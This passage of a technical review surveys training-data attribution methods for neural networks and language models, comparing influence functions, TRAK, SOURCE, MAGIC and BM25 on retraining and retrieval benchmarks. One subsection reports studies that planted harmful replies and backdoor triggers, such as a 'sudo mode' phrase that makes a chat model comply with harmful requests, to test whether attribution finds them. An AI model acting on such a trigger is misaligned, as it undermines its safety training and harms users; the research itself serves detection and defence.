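| 2 and 10 | −8 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 and 10 | −10 | 4.5 | 10.125 |

The scores rank the first two subsets in the wrong order and the other two correctly. Two ranks are off by one, so the Spearman correlation is $1 - 6 \times 2 / (4 \times 15) = 0.8$.

The formula had a high LDS, 0.8, even though it underestimated the two large losses by half or more. Multiplying every score by a thousand would not change the LDS. A user who wants to know how much a model will change needs a different measure, such as the average error in the predicted loss.

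The LDS can also be high when the top of the ranking is wrong. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a group's effect is the sum of its examples' effects, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual effects is the same over random subsets as over individual examples. Suppose 10,000 examples have normally distributed effects with a standard deviation of 1, so the largest is about 4. A method scores all of them correctly except ten examples with no effect, which it scores at 5. Its ten top-ranked examples are then all wrong, but its LDS is about 0.99, because ten examples hardly change the sum over a random half.

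Noise lowers the LDS too. If Vary and colleagues' noise estimate for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 also holds for Park and colleagues' models, even a perfect method would have an expected LDS of only about 0.77 with five models per subset.

### When summed scores mislead

Step 3 assumes that the effect of a group is the sum of its members' effects. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) had already tested this assumption on logistic regression in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing from 0.25 to 25 percent of the training data. They tried to make the formula fail by choosing groups that would change the model a lot, such as examples with similar features or examples that all pushed one test prediction the same way.

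The formula usually underestimated the effects, sometimes badly, but it ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. It also ranked naturally occurring groups well. In a language dataset written by crowdworkers, the summed scores of each worker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the effect of removing them.

The underestimation has the same cause as in the mean of four numbers, and the correction for leverage extends to groups. For $k$ copies of one example, each with leverage $h$, Koh and colleagues show that the real effect on a prediction is approximately the summed estimate divided by $1 - kh$. The summed estimates would still rank groups correctly if $kh$ were the same for every group, but it varies. They also constructed artificial datasets in which the summed estimates had the wrong sign. They could not explain why the estimates were so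 much more accurate on real data than the theory guarantees, and they left open whether the estimates would work as well for neural networks.

The ranking can go wrong when data are redundant. Suppose that a parameter $\theta$ measures how well a model has learned a fact, from 0 to 1. Each document that states the fact adds $\tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2$ to the loss, and regularisation adds $\tfrac12\theta^2$. With ten such documents, training ends at $\theta = 10/11$, or about 0.91. The formula predicts that removing one document lowers $\theta$ by about 0.008, so the ten scores add up to a predicted drop of 0.083. Removing all ten documents lowers $\theta$ from 0.91 to 0, which is 11 times the predicted drop.

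A second fact, with its own parameter, appears in only one document. Training ends with that parameter at 0.5. The formula predicts that removing the document will lower it by 0.25, but the actual drop is 0.5. The summed scores rank this one document far above the group of ten, although removing the group causes a drop nearly twice as large.

An LDS test would almost never expose this error. A random half of the data omits all ten documents about once in 1,024 draws, so a test with 100 subsets has less than a 10 percent chance of including one such case. But someone who wants a model to forget a fact would remove those ten documents together. A good LDS is therefore weak evidence that influence functions can predict the effect of filtering out a topic that many documents cover.

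The order of the training data also matters in neural networks. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) derives how the effect of one training step fades. Each later example with a similar gradient cancels part of that effect, so an early document on quantum computing matters less to the final model if many others on the subject follow. An influence function uses only the finished model, so it gives two copies of a document the same score wherever they appeared in training.

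Wang and colleagues applied their estimate, which accounts for the order of training, to a language model with 410 million parameters. Estimated influence was briefly high at the start of training, low for a long stretch, and then rose again towards the end. If that is right, scores from the final checkpoint miss a large source of variation among examples used only once in training.

### Scores from one or a few checkpoints

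Park and colleagues designed TRAK to score well on the LDS without thousands of retraining runs. It treats the network's output as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values. This turns the network into a logistic regression with each example's gradient as its input features. An accurate leave-one-out formula for logistic regression has existed since 1981. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection, applies a simplified version of that formula, and averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. The calculation is close to a Gauss-Newton influence function computed on compressed gradients.

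On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.355 with 100 models. With a smaller projection, training the models for 25 epochs instead of one raised the LDS from 0.100 to 0.308. Park and colleagues also compared several methods with *datamodels*, scores that they fitted directly to the outputs of a very large number of retrained models. The rank correlation with datamodels was 0.26 for TRAK, 0.03 for both influence functions and a form of gradient similarity, and zero for TracIn.

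*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the sources of TRAK's errors. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. The linear approximation adds a lot, but it still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Too much compression can make the influential examples impossible to identify. The proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most of the networks people use TRAK on.

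*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduced SOURCE, a method between influence functions and unrolled differentiation. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. In a direction with curvature $\kappa$, a segment whose learning rates add up to $S$ contributes $(1 - e^{-\kappa S})\,g/\kappa$, the response of a run that has not converged. Each later segment multiplies that contribution by its own $e^{-\kappa S}$. SOURCE takes its curvature from EK-FAC and needs only a few checkpoints (six in the experiments).

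SOURCE had a higher LDS than TRAK, TracIn and EK-FAC influence functions on nearly every task, and its advantage was clearest where the assumptions behind influence functions are least accurate. On networks trained for only three epochs, influence functions did worse than TracIn, which they had beaten on models near convergence. Other networks were trained on one dataset and then on a second. Influence functions cannot separate the two stages, so the SOURCE experiments had to pool the two datasets when computing them. This limitation matters for tracing a chatbot's behaviour to its pre-training data, because language models are also trained in stages, from pre-training to fine-tuning.

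Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on the same task in *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on reduced datasets and scored 50 queries. One of the methods, MAGIC, differentiates through the entire training run.

| Method | Information used | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 | 0.979 |
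| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, EK-FAC curvature | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC influence function | Final checkpoint | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | Final checkpoint, compressed gradients | 0.184 | 0.206 |

EK-FAC's 0.257 is well above chance, since its 95 percent interval is ±0.015. But a Pearson correlation of 0.295 means the scores account for about 9 percent of the variation between retrained models on a typical query.

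Using more accurate curvature can close part of the gap. Hong and colleagues measured this by retraining small networks about 5,000 times per setting, with 50 seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data. The exact Hessian had the highest LDS, and the Gauss-Newton Hessian was close behind. Next came the Gauss-Newton Hessian without curvature between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

The most harmful approximation depended on how long the network had trained. In an eight-layer network after ten epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton version accounted for 72 percent of the LDS lost between the exact Hessian and K-FAC. After 1,000 epochs it accounted for only 5 percent, and the largest share, 47 percent, came from ignoring curvature between layers. This is a problem for language models, which usually stop training early. However, Hong and colleagues discarded directions of very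 low curvature instead of using damping, so these shares may differ under the usual damped formula. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) offers a practical way to improve the curvature estimate by starting from EK-FAC and refining the result with an iterative solver.

Large models also force researchers to compress gradients. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) keep only the sign of each compressed coordinate, plus one scale per layer. On GPT-2, where an uncompressed gradient takes 162 megabytes per example, their method predicted retraining better than other compression methods that used 16 times as much storage. For models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, they checked only how well the compressed scores reproduced less compressed ones. This shows that the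 further compression loses little, but not how well either version predicts retraining at that size.

### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) changed both the method and the target. It fixed the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so that the same training set always gives the same model. It then predicted how one particular run would have turned out with different data.

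Give each training example a weight $w_i$, equal to 1 in the original run. With all randomness fixed, the query's loss is a definite function $f(w)$ of these weights. MAGIC computes its exact slope in every weight and predicts the loss after removing a group $S$ by adding up the slopes:

$$f(\text{without } S) \approx f(\text{all data}) - \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

The method finds the slopes by working backwards from the last training step to the first, tracking how a small change at each step would have altered the final loss. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so it saves a few and recomputes the rest as needed. Ilyas and Engstrom call the result the exact influence function. The method is unrolled differentiation without approximations, and its result agrees with the inverse-Hessian formula only under conditions like those of Mlodozeniec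 and colleagues' theorem.

With a random 1 percent of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the better of TRAK and EK-FAC. For Gemma-2B, an instruction-tuned language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the other two did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the effects correctly, while the TRAK and EK-FAC predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC was less accurate when more data was removed. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, its LDS was 0.91 after removing 1 percent of the data and 0.78 after removing 5 percent.

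Like influence functions, MAGIC is a first-order method that extrapolates in a straight line from a slope and adds up the scores of separate examples. These results therefore show that the straight-line extrapolation cannot be what makes the EK-FAC scores inaccurate on these tasks. The slope that EK-FAC estimates must be wrong, at least as a description of this run. The linear response to reweighting, which Schioppa and colleagues had singled out as the assumption they could not repair, evidently can hold for a whole fine-tuning run, and even for an image network trained from scratch.

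Much of the usual error probably comes from reconstructing a long training run from its last checkpoint. The GPT-2 comparison supports this only in part. SOURCE uses the same kind of curvature as EK-FAC but draws on several checkpoints, and it closes about 18 percent of the gap between EK-FAC and MAGIC. The rest of the gap could come from the curvature approximation, from treating each segment of training as uniform, or from ignoring when each example appeared. Nobody has yet separated these causes. One way would be to run SOURCE with exact curvature on a small network and increase the number of segments until it matches MAGIC.

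MAGIC also needs training to be *smooth*, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training recipes are not smooth, and that in such cases no method that adds up scores can work well. One can often find a smooth variant. Another option is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the data from those steps. MAGIC's success shows that a linear estimate is good enough for some smooth training runs, but an arbitrary language model may not have been trained in such a run.

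### The cost of many queries

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each query, and each pass takes three to five times as long as the training itself. For a single CIFAR-10 image, this takes about 15 minutes on one GPU, much less than TRAK or EK-FAC. A thousand images take a thousand times as long with MAGIC, but hardly longer than one image with TRAK or EK-FAC. Users also need to be able to rerun the training, so they can't use MAGIC for the pre-training of most published models.

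The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so a single backward pass can measure any weighted combination of queries. Chen and colleagues use this to reduce the number of passes. Their method, SPELL, makes a limited number of such measurements, each paired with a forward pass, and estimates every query's scores from them.

When 1 percent of the data was removed, SPELL with 50 backward passes for 500 queries had an LDS of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories. With 100 passes it reached 0.45 and 0.55. A separate pass for each of the 500 queries gave 0.91 and 0.995. Using a tenth of the passes therefore cut the LDS by more than half, to the range that TRAK and SOURCE reach in their own tests.

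A companion method, MAGE, is designed to reproduce the scores' numerical values. With 50 passes on CIFAR-10, its relative error was 0.49, compared with 0.84 for SPELL, but its LDS was only 0.24. The two measures can disagree because queries with large scores dominate the relative error, while the LDS counts every query equally.

### Longer runs and other seeds

*MathaMAGICal* tested MAGIC on language models that were learning arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal procedures, and code. The test problems required an addition followed by a multiplication, an order that never occurred in training.

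On a full run of 30,518 steps with an 86-million-parameter model, 45 percent of the scores were not finite numbers. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step as it was calculated backwards through the run, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 32-bit arithmetic can't represent numbers above about $10^{38}$. Capping the derivative kept the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for the other. With 12 retrained models per seed, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

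Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. The researchers started from a saved checkpoint, trained for 100 more steps and attributed the outcome only to the data in those steps. For a model with 152 million parameters, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 at four different stages of learning. Gradient similarity, computed at a single checkpoint and tested on the same retrained models, had an LDS near zero. But the smaller model's LDS fell to −0.08 over 400 steps, and to 0.08 with batches of 64 text blocks instead of 512. Because the number of steps and the batch size changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

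Even accurate scores applied only to the run they came from. When *MathaMAGICal* scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rank correlation between the runs' scores was at most 0.09, so a block that helped in one run was almost as likely to hurt in another.

This affects how to interpret the gap between MAGIC and its rivals. Suppose each run's effects are the sum of a part common to all runs and an independent part specific to that run. If two runs correlate at 0.09, even a perfect estimate of the common part correlates with any single run at only $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$. A method that estimates average effects would therefore score poorly in a fixed-seed test, however good it was. This may matter less for the GPT-2 comparison, since fine-tuned models vary less between runs, but nobody has reported how well MAGIC's scores agree between seeds in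 that setting.

A developer who wants to filter data for the next model needs the part of the scores that is common to runs with different seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging MAGIC's scores over several seeds. With a correlation of 0.09 between runs, the average over 10 runs would correlate with the common part at about 0.70, and the average over 100 runs at about 0.95. That many runs would take a lot of compute for a large model.

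Patterns across formats were more stable than the ranking of individual blocks. Worked examples and isolated facts were consistently 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5 percent of blocks, and among the most harmful 5 percent, as among all blocks. These extremes cancelled out, so each format's average score was close to zero, and adding up the scores would predict that removing either format has little effect.

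The researchers then deleted whole formats and trained for eight epochs. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. Without isolated facts, it solved 126. Worked examples had the same layout as the test problems, so the model may have lost the answer format as well as the arithmetic. The deletion also covered far more training than the 100-step windows. Still, the model needed a format whose scores averaged almost zero, even though the LDS on random removals had reached 0.99.

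## Experiments in which the responsible training data are known

Retraining on random subsets tests how well scores predict a model's outputs, but it doesn't show which documents should rank first for a given query. Some researchers therefore design experiments in which the responsible documents are known in advance. They add documents containing, for example, an invented fact or harmful replies to the training data, and check whether those documents get the highest scores for queries that depend on them. Or they choose a property that already occurs in the data, train one model on all the data and another without the documents that have the property, and keep the queries that only the first model gets right.

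Both designs identify a group of responsible documents but don't measure how much each one matters, so researchers usually judge the scores by how well they retrieve that group. *Precision* is the share of the top-ranked documents that belong to the group, and *recall* is the share of the group that appears among the top-ranked documents. A search engine can do well on both measures without access to the model, so the comparison with BM25 is especially important here.

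### Harmful replies and backdoor triggers

Some of the worst results for influence functions on language models come from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They tested gradient similarity and two approximations of the influence formula, LiSSA and DataInf. Their baseline was *representation similarity*, which compares the model's internal activations on two texts and needs no gradients.

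The fine-tuning data in one task mixed 20 harmful question-and-answer pairs with up to 230 harmless ones. Llama 2 complied with 0.48 percent of new harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, and with 90.48 percent after fine-tuning on a mixture. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example for a harmful reply was one of the 20 harmful pairs.

| Model and harmful share of the data | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
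|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Mistral, 50% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Llama 2, 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Mistral, 8% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 10.0% | 96.0% |

Picking an example at random would succeed 8 percent of the time in the lower rows, so 0.1 percent is far worse than chance. A few harmless examples with very large gradients could cause this by ranking first for almost every query, whereas noise alone would not.

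The other two tasks gave similar results. When Li and colleagues planted a single backdoor trigger (a phrase such as "sudo mode" that makes the model comply with harmful requests), the gradient methods ranked an example with that trigger first for 72 to 82 percent of queries. With five different triggers, the figure fell to between 16 and 43 percent, while representation similarity stayed above 95 percent. In the third task, a method succeeded if its top-ranked example belonged to the same class as the query. All methods did well on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, but the gradient methods did badly on emotions and on grammatical transformations. Models fine-tuned only on examples selected by representation similarity also did better on those two datasets.

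One of the three explanations Li and colleagues offer is that damping removes the curvature correction. They argue that the Hessian of a LoRA model has low rank, meaning that the loss is flat in most directions, so $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$ and the formula reduces to gradient similarity. The nearly identical results for LiSSA and gradient similarity fit this explanation, but low rank alone would not produce them. In a direction with curvature 10 and damping of 0.1, the damped inverse is about 0.1, whereas $I/\lambda$ gives 10. These few curved directions are the ones that matter, because with the Gauss-Newton Hessian and the usual loss, every training example's gradient lies within them. It is more likely that the damping or the solver settings suppressed the correction in these experiments, in which case they mostly tested gradient similarity. The experiments also did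 not include EK-FAC.

Another proposed cause of the poor results is uncertain convergence. The accuracy of the gradient methods fluctuated during fine-tuning, while representation similarity stayed accurate. DataInf's accuracy rose and fell with that of gradient similarity, so the instability seems to come from the gradients.

The explanation they consider most fundamental is that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data removed the model's safety training. This is a good reason not to measure influence by distance, but the influence score is calculated by multiplying the estimated parameter change by the query's gradient, so two changes of equal length can have opposite scores.

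Representation similarity may have succeeded partly because the harmless examples were ordinary instructions that looked nothing like the harmful ones. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test. It hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, then added safe replies, such as refusals, to similar unsafe requests. Detection was scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Adding the safe replies lowered representation similarity's score from 0.989 to 0.585 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and EK-FAC's from 0.609 to 0.334 on a smaller one. The score of a classifier trained to recognise unsafe content fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

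The refusals are a useful test because they resemble the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour. A method that estimates causal effects accurately should usually give the two groups scores with opposite signs.

### Invented facts and diluted scores

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built CATT, a benchmark in which they could vary properties of the training data separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on facts that exist nowhere else. In one task, each fact was that a made-up function always returns a particular made-up value. The names of the function and the value were both new to the model's vocabulary, so it could have learned the link only from the documents that state it. In the other task, the documents taught arbitrary rules for sending objects to one of two queues, such as that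 a suitcase with a red strap goes to the Birch queue. The queries used wording that appeared in none of the documents about these facts.

With 50 facts and $N$ documents per fact, Yu and colleagues measured recall, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that appeared among the $N$ top-ranked ones. A random ranking would score 0.02. On the function task, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 with one document per fact to 0.45 with 50, while TRAK's fell from 0.88 to 0.07. TRAK's drop was largely due to compression. When they stored 126,976 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000, its recall with 50 documents per fact was 0.51. BM25 found every document in every case, because the function's name appears in both the query and the documents.

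Redundancy makes the task harder for any method that estimates the effect of a single document. In the earlier example of a parameter that measures how well a model has learned a fact, removing the only document that states the fact lowers the parameter by 0.5. Removing one of 50 such documents lowers it by about 0.0004. Unrelated documents have no effect in that example, so exact scores would still rank the 50 first, but even small errors could place unrelated documents above them.

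The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of redundancy, however. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model was trained on each document 200 times when each fact had one document, but only four times when each had 50. Some of the fall in recall could come from this reduced repetition of each document.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to *dilution*, in which the few tokens that carry the fact are averaged with many that don't. A document's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, so its score is the average of their scores. Suppose that 4 tokens out of 240 each have a score of 10, and that the others have random scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The relevant tokens raise the document's score by $40/240 \approx 0.17$, but the noise in the average has a standard deviation of about $3/\sqrt{240} \approx 0.19$, so many unrelated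 documents will score higher.

The training loss makes dilution worse. The usual cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Its slope with respect to the model's raw output for that token is $p - 1$, which approaches zero as the model becomes confident. If the model has learned a fact well by the end of fine-tuning, it is confident about the tokens that state the fact, so their gradients almost vanish.

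Yu and colleagues replaced this loss with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose slope for the correct token is always $-1$. For any other token $i$, with probability $p_i$, the slope is $p_i$ under cross-entropy and $p_i/(1-p)$ under the log-odds. All the slopes therefore differ by the same factor:

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1 - p)\, \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

The cross-entropy gradient is half as large as the log-odds gradient for a token with $p = 0.5$, but only a thousandth as large for a token with $p = 0.999$.

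Zhang and Zhang had found a similar problem in wide networks, where the model's small error on examples it has learned makes the formula underestimate their effects. The log-odds gradient doesn't shrink with that error, so it may give a more accurate estimate for a token that the model could have learned only from this document. But it gives full weight to tokens that any model would predict. The resulting score doesn't estimate the response to reweighting the real training loss, so it can only be useful as a ranking.

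The other change was to score each document by the average of its ten highest token scores. The table shows recall before and after both changes, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact. In the middle column, every fact document had a matching *distractor*, a single line with the same wording as the queries but about a different function.

| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
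|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Averaged over the three settings, the gain ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for gradient similarity. The gradients therefore contained the evidence, but the usual way of combining them had hidden it. Even so, the best corrected methods only matched BM25 on the function task and remained far behind it on routing rules. Users also have to choose how many tokens to keep. The best number was larger for routing rules, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that real applications have no known answer to tune it against.

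Part of the trouble with distractors came from averaging scores over tokens, which favoured them because they were about 12 tokens long, while the fact documents had around 240. Summing the token scores instead raised EK-FAC's recall from 0.06 to 0.44 with cross-entropy and from 0.18 to 0.99 with log-odds. If training weights every token equally, the sum also better estimates the effect of removing a whole document.

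### Properties removed from pre-training data

Fine-tuning on invented facts differs a lot from learning a language from a large corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and studied properties that occur naturally in the text, four of them grammatical. One was the use of quantifiers after "there", where "There are few cars" is correct but "There are all cars" is not. For each property, they removed the sentences that a syntactic filter matched, trained a second model on the rest, and kept the sentence pairs that only the model trained on the full corpus judged correctly.

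They then ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the share of the top ten that had the target property was 86 percent for "there" sentences, 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself", and 51 percent for the other two phenomena, which were question word order and words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation.

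K-FAC was the best of three gradient methods on all four phenomena and close to the best on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Sindlinger and colleagues left out the eigenvalue correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC because it did not clearly help. The correction had made a large difference in Hong and colleagues' small networks. BM25 found reflexives perfectly, but compared with the best gradient method, it did equally well on questions and worse on the rest.

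The 86 percent describes only the minority of queries for which removing the "there" sentences made a difference. Removal had little effect on the larger models' accuracy, perhaps because the filter missed some of these sentences. For reflexives and "anymore", good rankings required the incorrect sentence as a contrast, which a user with a single output to explain may not have. The results come from one random seed, and the researchers scored only a sample of about 5 million training sentences.

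For facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital, a sentence had to mention both entities to count as a hit. At most 35 percent of the top ten sentences were hits for a model trained on a general corpus, and at most 26 percent for one trained on Wikipedia. Among the top ten sentences that K-FAC found for the Wikipedia model, 19 percent mentioned both entities and 66 percent mentioned only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to scaling every gradient to length one, which gives a single name in a very short text a large weight.

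BM25's low precision on facts is partly due to the contrast between a correct and an incorrect statement. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the difference between their BM25 scores depends only on whether a sentence mentions France or Germany. BM25 did substantially better when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

Many of the sentences without the target property were still grammatically related to the query. A model could learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee", because in both sentences a pronoun has to agree with "boy". This resemblance makes an effect plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Dai and colleagues (2026) that tested the effect directly for 15 grammatical phenomena. Removing the most influential sentences that the filters had not matched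 lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. At least some of these sentences therefore contributed to the model's accuracy, even though they count as mistakes in a precision score.

### Why benchmarks disagree about BM25

Much of the doubt about gradient methods for tracing facts goes back to *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), in which Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts with one name masked. They selected facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and looked for the training sentences that state them. They tested TracIn because they considered the Hessian-based formula too computationally demanding.

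The main measure was the *mean reciprocal rank*. A query scores 1 if the top-ranked sentence states the fact, ½ if the first such sentence is in second place, and so on. BM25 averaged 0.78. TracIn averaged 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning and 0.62 with checkpoints from pre-training. TracIn scored lower even though it had to rank only the correct sentences and a few hundred others, which can only raise its score.

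Akyürek and colleagues suspected that the test favoured BM25, because the queries and the correct sentences used the same names and the model's loss on many facts was already low before fine-tuning. When the loss on a fact starts near zero, the gradients are too small to trace it, a problem they call *saturation*. They therefore built a second dataset with invented entities, each of which had four spellings, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". On this dataset, TracIn had a perfect mean reciprocal rank and BM25 had 0.88. But TracIn again ranked only a selection of candidates, so its score is an upper limit and does not establish that it would beat BM25 in a search of the whole dataset.

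*FASTTRACK* (2024) gives more direct evidence about wording. Paraphrasing the queries in FTRACE-TREX, Akyürek and colleagues' original dataset, greatly reduced BM25's precision and recall. TracIn also had a superficial bias towards retrieving sentences in which the same word was masked.

In DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues reduced the overlap by changing an entity in the supporting texts, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that the texts taught a false fact. The table compares the benchmarks. Different rows use different measures, so numbers can only be compared within a row.

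| Benchmark | Overlap between query and supporting texts | BM25 | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTRACE-TREX (mean reciprocal rank) | Same names | 0.78 | 0.62 (TracIn) |
| FTRACE-SYNTH, with invented entities (mean reciprocal rank) | Several spellings of each name | 0.88 | 1.00 (TracIn, upper limit) |
| DATE-LM, Pythia-1B (recall in the top 50) | One entity replaced | 0.305 | 0.465 (EK-FAC) |
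| CATT functions (recall in the top $N$) | Same unique function name | 1.00 | 0.59 (EK-FAC) |

BM25 wins on benchmarks where a distinctive name appears in both the query and the texts, and loses where the designers remove this overlap. The benchmarks also differ in training set size, models and gradient methods, so wording may not be the only cause of this pattern, but the paraphrasing result supports wording as a cause.

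DATE-LM is weaker evidence for influence functions than the table suggests. On Pythia-1B, BM25, a word-search method, and EK-FAC had nearly equal mean reciprocal ranks (0.771 and 0.766). On Llama-3.2-1B, representation similarity had higher recall than EK-FAC (0.552 and 0.485). The 8-billion-parameter model was too large for the study's EK-FAC implementation, and unnormalised gradient similarity had lower recall than BM25 on it. Weakening BM25 helped the other methods in general and gave influence functions no special advantage.

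### Stating a fact and causing an answer

These retrieval scores all assume that the documents stating a fact are the ones that caused the model's answer. Yu and colleagues tested this assumption on FTRACE-TREX by retraining. They fine-tuned a smaller mT5 model with 300 million parameters and chose 50 facts that it had learned during fine-tuning. According to the dataset's annotations, 11,522 of the 1.56 million training examples state at least one of these facts.

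They then removed 11,522 examples at a time, chosen either from the annotations or by a method's ranking, and fine-tuned the pre-trained model again on the rest. They averaged the results over eight random seeds for the gradient methods and three for BM25 and the annotated set. Models retrained on all the data answered 86 percent of the 50 queries correctly on average. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

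| How they chose the examples to remove | Share of annotated examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts with the same relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| Gradient similarity, cross-entropy | 8% | 7 | 3.1 |
| Gradient similarity, log-odds | 17% | 22 | 8.4 |
| TRAK, as published | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
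| EK-FAC, cross-entropy | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 | 15.3 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds, top ten tokens | 28% | 46 | 13.9 |

Removing every example that the annotators had linked to the facts lowered the model's score by only 9 points. Removing the examples that EK-FAC selected lowered it by up to five times as much, even though they left out most of the annotated ones. This is some of the strongest evidence for influence functions in a language model, because it concerns ordinary retraining and BM25 does much worse. It also undermines the earlier result on this dataset, where BM25 did better by finding examples that the model mostly didn't need. Park and colleagues had reported the same pattern when they compared BM25 with TRAK.

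EK-FAC's selection also lowered accuracy on facts outside the 50 that had the same relations, such as other people's places of birth, by 14 or 15 points. Yu and colleagues note that some of the top-ranked examples teach the usual pattern of answers for a relation. Accuracy on facts with other relations changed by at most 4 points. Subtracting the drop on the other same-relation facts still leaves a large gap, with roughly 30 points for EK-FAC and 8 for the annotated examples.

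For several reasons, a model can give the right answer without having seen the sentences that state it. mT5's pre-training data included Wikipedia, so fine-tuning may have brought out knowledge the model already partly had. A sentence can also imply a fact without stating it. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a model learning that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu. The annotations may also be incomplete.

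Sindlinger and colleagues' factual experiment, in which they also controlled the pre-training data, supports the same conclusion. Of the 601 facts with enough mentions in the general corpus, the full model got 18.8 percent right, or about 113. When the researchers removed the sentences that mention both of a fact's entities, along with many that mention just one, the model lost 52 of these. For Wikipedia, it lost 261 of about 660. In both cases, the model retained more than half of the facts. The filter may have missed some sentences, but a model can also get a fact right because the answer is common or because it generalizes from related facts.

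The facts in CATT are invented, so the model could not have known them already, and the documents about a function are, as a group, necessary for the answer. But with 50 documents about the same function, the model would probably answer correctly without any particular one. Texts about the other 49 functions probably also help the model learn how to turn a description of a function into an answer, but recall counts them as irrelevant. CATT's high recall after the two corrections therefore shows that gradients can be used to find the documents that contain a fact. The retraining on FTRACE-TREX is the better evidence that high scores can identify causes.

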